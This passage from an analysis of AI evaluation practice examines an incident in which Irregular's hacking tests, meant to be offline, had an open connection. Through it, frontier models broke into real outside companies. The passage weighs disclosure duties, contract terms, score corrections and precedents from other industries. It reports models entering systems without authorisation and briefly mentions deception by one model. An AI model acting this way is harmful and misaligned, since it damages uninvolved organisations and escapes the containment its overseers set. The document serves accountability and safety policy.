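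The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. A test that was meant to be offline but had an open connection fits this definition, even if the model never used the connection. An evaluator that followed the practices would therefore report the faulty environment once it knew about the fault, including for customers whose models had behaved well. This may be the most useful part of the advice for shared tests, since reporting a near-miss at one developer could prevent a break-in at another.

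### The organisations left out of the advice

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies wrote their advice for the wrong organisations. It addresses those that train, evaluate or use AI agents, but none of the outside organisations on his list was training or evaluating an agent when a model attacked it. By his own count, the four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He thinks the true number is more than 80. He has a commercial interest in the issue, since he sells services to the kind of company he describes.

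He is right about the audience. The agencies advise a developer to revoke stolen credentials that it controls, but the developer can't change the passwords of a company that its model entered. That company has to change them itself, and the practices include no instructions for it.

He also notes that companies often keep security logs for 90 days, so the evidence may be gone before a developer contacts them. The timing at Irregular supports him. By the time Google heard about its runs in May, 90-day logs at the affected companies may have been close to expiring or already gone. Any such log of Anthropic's January incident would have expired long before Anthropic found the incident. The transcript might be the only surviving record of what the model did, so the recommendation to share transcripts matters more than it first appears.

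The agencies did consider affected organisations, so the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. They advise developers and evaluators to notify these organisations, share evidence with them and set up a channel for receiving their reports. An organisation that has never heard of Irregular can't prepare specifically for an attack from its tests, so most of the duty has to fall on the companies running the tests. The greater weakness is that the advice is voluntary. If a developer doesn't notify an affected organisation, that organisation gains nothing from the practices and may not know it has a claim.

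### How each rule applies

| Rule | Party bound | Deadline and recipient | Result on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; Office of Emergency Services | Probably not reportable; the best argument concerns deception by Mythos 5 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; office in the Department of Financial Services | Not in force until 1 January 2027; similar events would probably not qualify |
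| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; auditors have some duties from 2028 | 72 hours; emergency management agency and attorney general | Reporting duty begins in 2027; similar events would probably not qualify |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; AI Office | Arguable if a released model copied personal data that EU law protects; doubtful for unreleased models |
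| EU code of practice | Developers that signed, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; AI Office | Arguable, even before release; depends on whether the breach was serious |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813, in their 2025 forms | AI auditors and certifying bodies | No clear duty to report a fault in a test | Contract testing is probably outside SB 813 and possibly inside AB 1405 |
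| GDPR breach rules | The organisation that held the data | 72 hours after becoming aware; data protection regulator | May bind an affected organisation; does not make the developer or Irregular report the break-in |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | None | Intent appears to be missing |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Anyone who knowingly seeks unauthorised access | None | Knowledge appears to be missing |
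| Negligence | Developers and Irregular, if they owed a duty of care | None | A claim is possible, but recoverable loss may be hard to prove |
| Contract | Irregular and each developer | Unknown; the contracts are not public | Affected organisations have no contract to rely on |
| US practices of October 2026 | Nobody; the advice is for developers and evaluators | No fixed deadline; affected parties, government and the public | Most of the incidents fit the definition, and the open connection was at least a near-miss |

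## What an evaluator that does not publish owes to others

Irregular has not published how many of its tests reached real systems, how many customers those tests involved, or how many outside organisations the models attacked. No law clearly required it to, and its customers have released some of the figures. But only Irregular can supply the totals, because each developer knows only about its own runs.

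### What Irregular's report left out

In early August, a spokesperson for Irregular would not tell The Record whether the fault had affected any other customers. The spokesperson said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant setup errors or undisclosed incidents. The difference was important because Irregular had closed the connection by then, but had also told Google about three break-ins that the public would not hear about until September.

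Irregular published its own report on 14 August, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). In it, Irregular explained how its engineers had chosen the fictional company's name and why its staff had found the attacks hard to detect. Irregular had disabled the affected evaluation, was expanding its manual review of what models do, and was setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had already reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them.

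The report contains almost no numbers. Irregular wrote of "a few" interactions and "a handful" of cases. Its one figure is a rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, and readers can't work out a total from it because Irregular didn't say how many simulations it had run. The most incidents there could have been is 4 if it ran 50,000 simulations and 99 if it ran a million. Irregular also left out the dates of the tests, which settings were wrong, and who was responsible for each repair.

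Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the report contained "a lot of marketing spin" and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He was nearly right, but outsiders could eventually check the claim that Irregular had waited for all relevant customers to comment, and it became much less credible once Google came forward.

Some of Woodward's other criticisms are weaker, including his argument that Irregular gave three incompatible explanations for the name match: human error, a domain too obscure to find, and new domains that can appear after engineers build a test. Missing an obscure domain can itself be a human error, and Irregular presented new domains as a general lesson, not as the cause of this case. The better objection is that obscurity is a poor excuse, because a domain lookup finds a registered name however obscure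 it is.

Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before it began selling tests. That is a fair complaint, because a hacking test depends on somebody noticing when the model starts to attack a real target.

Irregular wrote that it had "ensured that the affected parties were notified", but it didn't say who had contacted them or when. The Record incorrectly reported that Irregular had not said whether anyone had notified the affected organisations.

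### Irregular's reasons for saying so little

Irregular said it was cautious because its customers had their own disclosure processes and an investigation was unfinished. It could also have argued that details might expose the organisations the models had attacked.

An evaluator can be justified in withholding some information. A transcript could reveal what an unreleased model can do. A description of the real company's website could lead criminals to it, and Irregular had called the site easy to exploit. A company that publishes a total number of incidents too early may have to correct it, as Anthropic did after finding its fourth incident.

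But a firm can publish a total without naming anyone, and if it is still investigating, it can write "at least four" and raise the number later. The Blaze accepted that one faulty scenario could explain several disclosures, but pointed out that readers still don't know how many real systems the models compromised.

An evaluator with few customers has a stronger case for confidentiality. If Irregular had announced in mid-August that the fault affected four developers, when only three had come forward, journalists would have suspected Google, which Irregular had already named as a client. Irregular could still have said that it could not confirm whether every affected customer had commented. That would have protected Google without implying that the public list was complete.

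### Whom an evaluator should tell

The organisations that the models attacked have the strongest claim to information. They never agreed to take part, and their stolen passwords may still work. The developer often has the better record of when the model entered, which accounts it used and what it left behind, so it may be sensible for the developer to contact them. The evaluator should still confirm that the developer has done so, and contact them itself if not.

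Irregular said in a September statement, quoted by TechRadar, that the investigation included contact with the affected organisations. Google said it had made sure that the three organisations affected in its case were aware, according to The Business Times. Neither company said who made contact. An evaluator should at least give affected organisations its own name, since it ran the network. They may also need the developer's name to bring a claim, and a contract between the evaluator and the developer is a poor reason to withhold it.

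Other customers need less detail, but even those with no known incident need a warning. They may have had an incident that nobody has found, and their scores may be wrong. Irregular says it notified "all relevant labs". If "relevant" meant only labs with known incidents, a developer whose model had behaved well might still not know about the open connection.

An evaluator should give a regulator its customers' names as well as the facts about the fault. The regulator can keep the names confidential while it compares reports from several evaluators, so commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to telling a regulator than to making a public announcement. However, no regulator currently supervises evaluators, and one that received hundreds of trivial reports might overlook the important one. A duty to report would therefore have to be limited to serious faults.

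The public needs enough information to judge whether the tests were sound, but it doesn't need names or transcripts. Irregular's results appear in developers' system cards and in assessments it publishes under its own name. A firm that asks readers to rely on its results should tell them when a fault may have affected those results.

Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues more broadly for openness, because the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too immature for the public to rely on opaque judgements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything, because some evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic puts more trust in outside evaluators, and wants them to see that evidence and publish their conclusions. Both positions are compatible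 with publishing the number of faulty runs, which would do little to help attackers or competitors.

### Whether the fault affects earlier scores

Irregular didn't address in its report whether the fault changed any test results. An open connection can raise a model's score by letting it look up an answer or download a useful tool. It can also lower the score if the model wastes its token budget on a real company unrelated to the test.

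An evaluator can calculate how large the error might be. Suppose a model succeeded in 280 of 1,000 runs, a score of 28%. According to the network logs, it used the open connection in 30 runs and succeeded in 20 of them. If it would have failed all 30 in a sealed environment, its total would have been 260 successes. If it would have succeeded in all 30, the total would have been 290. The score without the fault must therefore lie between 26% and 29%.

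In general, if a model had *s* successes in *n* runs, and the runs that used the connection include *a* successes and *b* failures, the score without the fault lies between

(*s* − *a*) / *n* and (*s* + *b*) / *n*.

This assumes that the open connection made no difference to the other runs.

If the connection affected only 1 run in 10,000, it could hardly change an average. But Irregular's figure counts incidents. A model could have used the internet harmlessly in many more runs, and Irregular hasn't published how many.

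A single run matters much more when an evaluator reports whether a model solved a task at least once. If the model's only success in 50 attempts used the internet, the evaluator may have to change the result from solved to unsolved. Irregular reported this measure for GPT-5.6 Sol, but nothing published shows whether any of the model's successful runs took place in the faulty environment.

The fault could also distort comparisons. If a new model used the connection more often than its older baseline model, the evaluator might mistake better access for greater ability. An overstated score would probably make a developer more cautious than necessary, but an understated one is more dangerous because the developer might release the model with too little protection.

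The fault probably didn't change most average scores by much, but that is a guess until somebody checks. The evaluator could leave out every run that used the connection, recalculate the results, and repeat any test whose conclusion changes. None of the companies appears to have published such a check.

### When the developer stays silent

An evaluator could argue that telling the developer is enough, because the developer knows its own model best and separate public accounts may contradict each other. This worked reasonably well for Anthropic and OpenAI, which both published within a week of learning about their incidents.

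It did not work for Google, which said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google argued its model had done no damage and considered that its safety checks had worked as intended.

This description is generous to a model that stopped only after entering three companies' systems. But even if Google was right about Gemini, its argument did not apply to Irregular's environment. Google was deciding whether its own model's behaviour deserved an announcement, so it had little reason to ask whether the public could still rely on Irregular's other tests.

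When the fault is the evaluator's own, the evaluator should announce it by a fixed date, as well as telling the developer. The announcement should not name customers, and each developer should decide what to say about its own model. If customers know the date in advance, they can publish first, but they can't delay the evaluator indefinitely.

The evaluator and its customers need to agree on this before a test, because a developer may regard any incident as its own secret. Even METR, which aims to publish its evidence, treats information about developers' internal incidents as highly sensitive, in the same category as release dates and details of how developers train their models (METR, 2026).

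The same post shows that an evaluator can describe its own failures without naming a customer. In March, attackers exploited a flaw in a METR researcher's application and stole a key for using publicly available AI models. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of free credits that a developer had given METR. In May, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some sensitive model output, though it found no evidence that the attackers had read it. METR gave the cause of each incident and the repairs it had made, but didn't name the developer that had supplied the credits.

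METR's example also has weaknesses. The post came out almost four months after the second incident, and METR changed some minor wording after showing it to several AI companies. METR had promised an update on whether models attacked outsiders during its own evaluations, but the list of publications on its website up to 5 November does not include one.

### What evaluators may publish

Irregular's contracts are not public, but OpenAI reviewed Irregular's GPT-5 assessment before publication. The extracts OpenAI has released from its agreements with evaluators require them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. They also class the output of unreleased models, the evaluator's work product and the contract terms as confidential.

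An evaluator could argue that it may freely describe an open connection in its own network, because the fault isn't information about OpenAI. The number of affected runs is harder to classify. The evaluator may have taken it from transcripts that contain confidential output, so a cautious lawyer would ask OpenAI before disclosing it.

One contract extract lets the evaluator disclose whatever a law or court order requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure. A legal duty to report would therefore also protect the evaluator, because a customer couldn't use such a contract to stop it from reporting.

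Anthropic now has three tiers of outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain details. Evaluators can publicly challenge these removals. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

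METR is in the top tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish findings about incidents as well as risks and safety practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how it builds its models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said which tier Irregular is in, but the lowest tier most resembles a commissioned test.

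OpenAI agreed terms with its embedded assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

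The UK AI Security Institute's agreements with developers do not appear to be public. But the institute named the models involved in its own July incident, so evidently either its agreements allowed this or the developers consented. The institute also risked less by naming them than Irregular would have, because it doesn't depend on developers for revenue.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What may stay secret | Can the evaluator say that something is missing? |
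|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular and its customers | Unknown, though OpenAI reviewed one assessment | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's 2025 terms | OpenAI must approve in writing | Output of unreleased models, work product and contract terms, among other things | The extracts do not address this |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, subject to redactions | Confidential information and unconfirmed statements by employees | Yes |
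| Anthropic, lowest tier | Anthropic must approve | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, middle tier | The evaluator, subject to redactions | Narrow categories | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic, top tier | METR, subject to redactions | Narrow categories, including customer data and some model details | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unknown, but it reports on its own incidents | Unknown | Unknown |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how one evaluator can report on several competing developers. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the same four developers that had incidents at Irregular. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether something important is missing, even if they don't know what it is.

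These terms mainly cover what an evaluator may reveal about a developer. None of the published terms requires an evaluator to report a fault in its own environment, so even with METR's publication rights, Irregular could have chosen not to report one.

### Rules that bind contractors in other industries

US nuclear regulations put a reporting duty directly on suppliers. Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers companies that supply nuclear facilities with safety-related parts or with related testing and inspection services. A supplier that finds a departure from the technical requirements normally has 60 days to assess whether the departure could create a substantial safety hazard, even if nobody has been harmed.

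If the supplier finds such a hazard, a director or responsible officer must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within two days of receiving the information, and in writing within 30 days. The written report must describe the defect and the repair, and state how many of the parts are in use and where. A supplier that can't assess the hazard must tell its customers within five working days of reaching that conclusion, so they can assess it. The last rule would suit an evaluator that knows a connection was open but lacks the transcripts needed to find out what the models did.

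A similar rule would have required Irregular to report the fault even if no model had used the connection. But the report might not have come any sooner, because Irregular learned of the fault on 27 July and a 60-day assessment could have lasted until 25 September, a week after Google confirmed its incidents. An evaluator can usually tell within hours that a network is open, so it should have a much shorter deadline.

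Under section 145.221 of Title 14, a certified American aircraft repair station must report a serious failure or defect in an aircraft part to the Federal Aviation Administration within 96 hours of discovering it. The station works for an airline or aircraft owner but doesn't need the customer's permission to report, so a contractor can have a duty to the authorities that overrides its customer's wish for secrecy. But the rule mainly concerns defects that a station finds in the parts it handles, so the closest equivalent for an AI evaluator would be reporting a dangerous fault in a customer's model.

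Testing laboratories follow a standard that offers a better precedent for handling doubtful scores. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 covers work that departs from a laboratory's own procedures or from what it agreed with the customer. The laboratory must assess how serious the problem is, including its effect on earlier results, and where necessary tell the customer and recall the work. This would clearly cover a test that ran with an internet connection when the customer had ordered it offline.

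The standard doesn't require a laboratory to tell the public, and it is voluntary unless a customer or regulator insists on it. AI developers could require it in their contracts, which would give them a right to corrected results but would not help the organisations that the models attacked. None of these three rules was designed for a test that damages an unrelated company, so a duty to that company would need a separate rule.

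### A notice that names no customer

An evaluator could meet most of its duty to the public with a short notice. Suppose the evaluator that built Hartwell Loaves, a simulated bakery, discovers on 8 September that version 7.2 of the environment has an open connection. The evaluator's records show 302 runs in that version, 212 for one developer and 90 for another. Three days after the discovery, it publishes a notice of what it knows, which it updates in October.

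| Item | First notice, 11 September | Update, 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One simulated machine could reach the internet in a test meant to be offline | The same; an outgoing block was missing |
| Dates | 1 June or earlier to 8 September | 18 May to 8 September |
| Runs in the faulty environment | 302 | 302 |
| Runs that used the connection | Not yet known | 14 |
| Developers with runs in the environment | 2 | 2 |
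| Outside organisations reached | At least 1 | 2 |
| Effect on scores | Under review | One result corrected |
| Status | Connection closed; known organisation notified; log search continuing | Log search complete; both organisations notified |

The notice doesn't mention Hartwell Loaves, because anyone who searched for that name would find the real bakery. It also separates the 302 runs that could have used the connection from the 14 that did. Without that distinction, readers might think that all 302 had gone wrong, or that only the 14 mattered.

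An evaluator with few customers may need to make the notice less specific. It could write "fewer than three" developers, much as statistical agencies often hide very small numbers that might identify someone. It could also give months instead of exact dates if the dates might reveal when a developer was preparing a release.

A notice like this would have been especially useful in mid-August, when the public count of affected developers was one too low. It would also have helped readers judge Irregular's claim that there was only one issue, by letting them compare the number of faults with the number of organisations reached.

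### Whether such duties would discourage testing

Developers might hire fewer outside evaluators if every mistake could become public. They could run the most dangerous tests themselves, and outsiders would then be less likely to notice a problem. This risk is serious because much outside testing is voluntary. A reporting rule should therefore apply to whoever runs the test, including the developer, so that developers can't avoid the rule by moving tests in-house.

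Small evaluators would also have to keep better records and pay for legal advice. The nuclear industry's history gives this concern some support. In the decades after Part 21 took effect, many manufacturers gave up their special nuclear quality programmes, and plants came to rely more on ordinary commercial parts that they or another company checked. The regulations were probably only part of the reason, because the American market for new reactors had also collapsed. The company that approves a commercial part for nuclear use takes on the reporting duty. An AI rule could likewise let a small evaluator pass some of the work to a large customer, as long as one of them remained responsible for the report.

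A badly designed duty could also encourage evaluators not to look for faults. If the deadline starts when an evaluator discovers a problem, the evaluator can avoid the deadline by not searching its logs. The rule would have to require evaluators to measure network access and search their logs regularly. Lower penalties for evaluators that report their own mistakes would also help.

Secrecy also harms testing. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, another company that tests models before release, told Semafor that evaluators probably need new best practices. Those will be harder to develop if evaluators can't learn how others' environments failed. Developers choosing an evaluator also can't distinguish a careful firm from one that has kept its mistakes quiet, so the careful firm gains little from its record.

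Warning affected organisations and customers is a small burden on an evaluator compared with the harm it can prevent, so fear of discouraging tests is a poor reason not to require it. That concern is more reasonable for public notices, which could damage a small firm's reputation over a trivial error. A sensible threshold for a public notice would be an unplanned connection that gave a model with reduced safeguards access to real systems. The fault at Irregular would have met this threshold even if every model had stayed inside the simulation.
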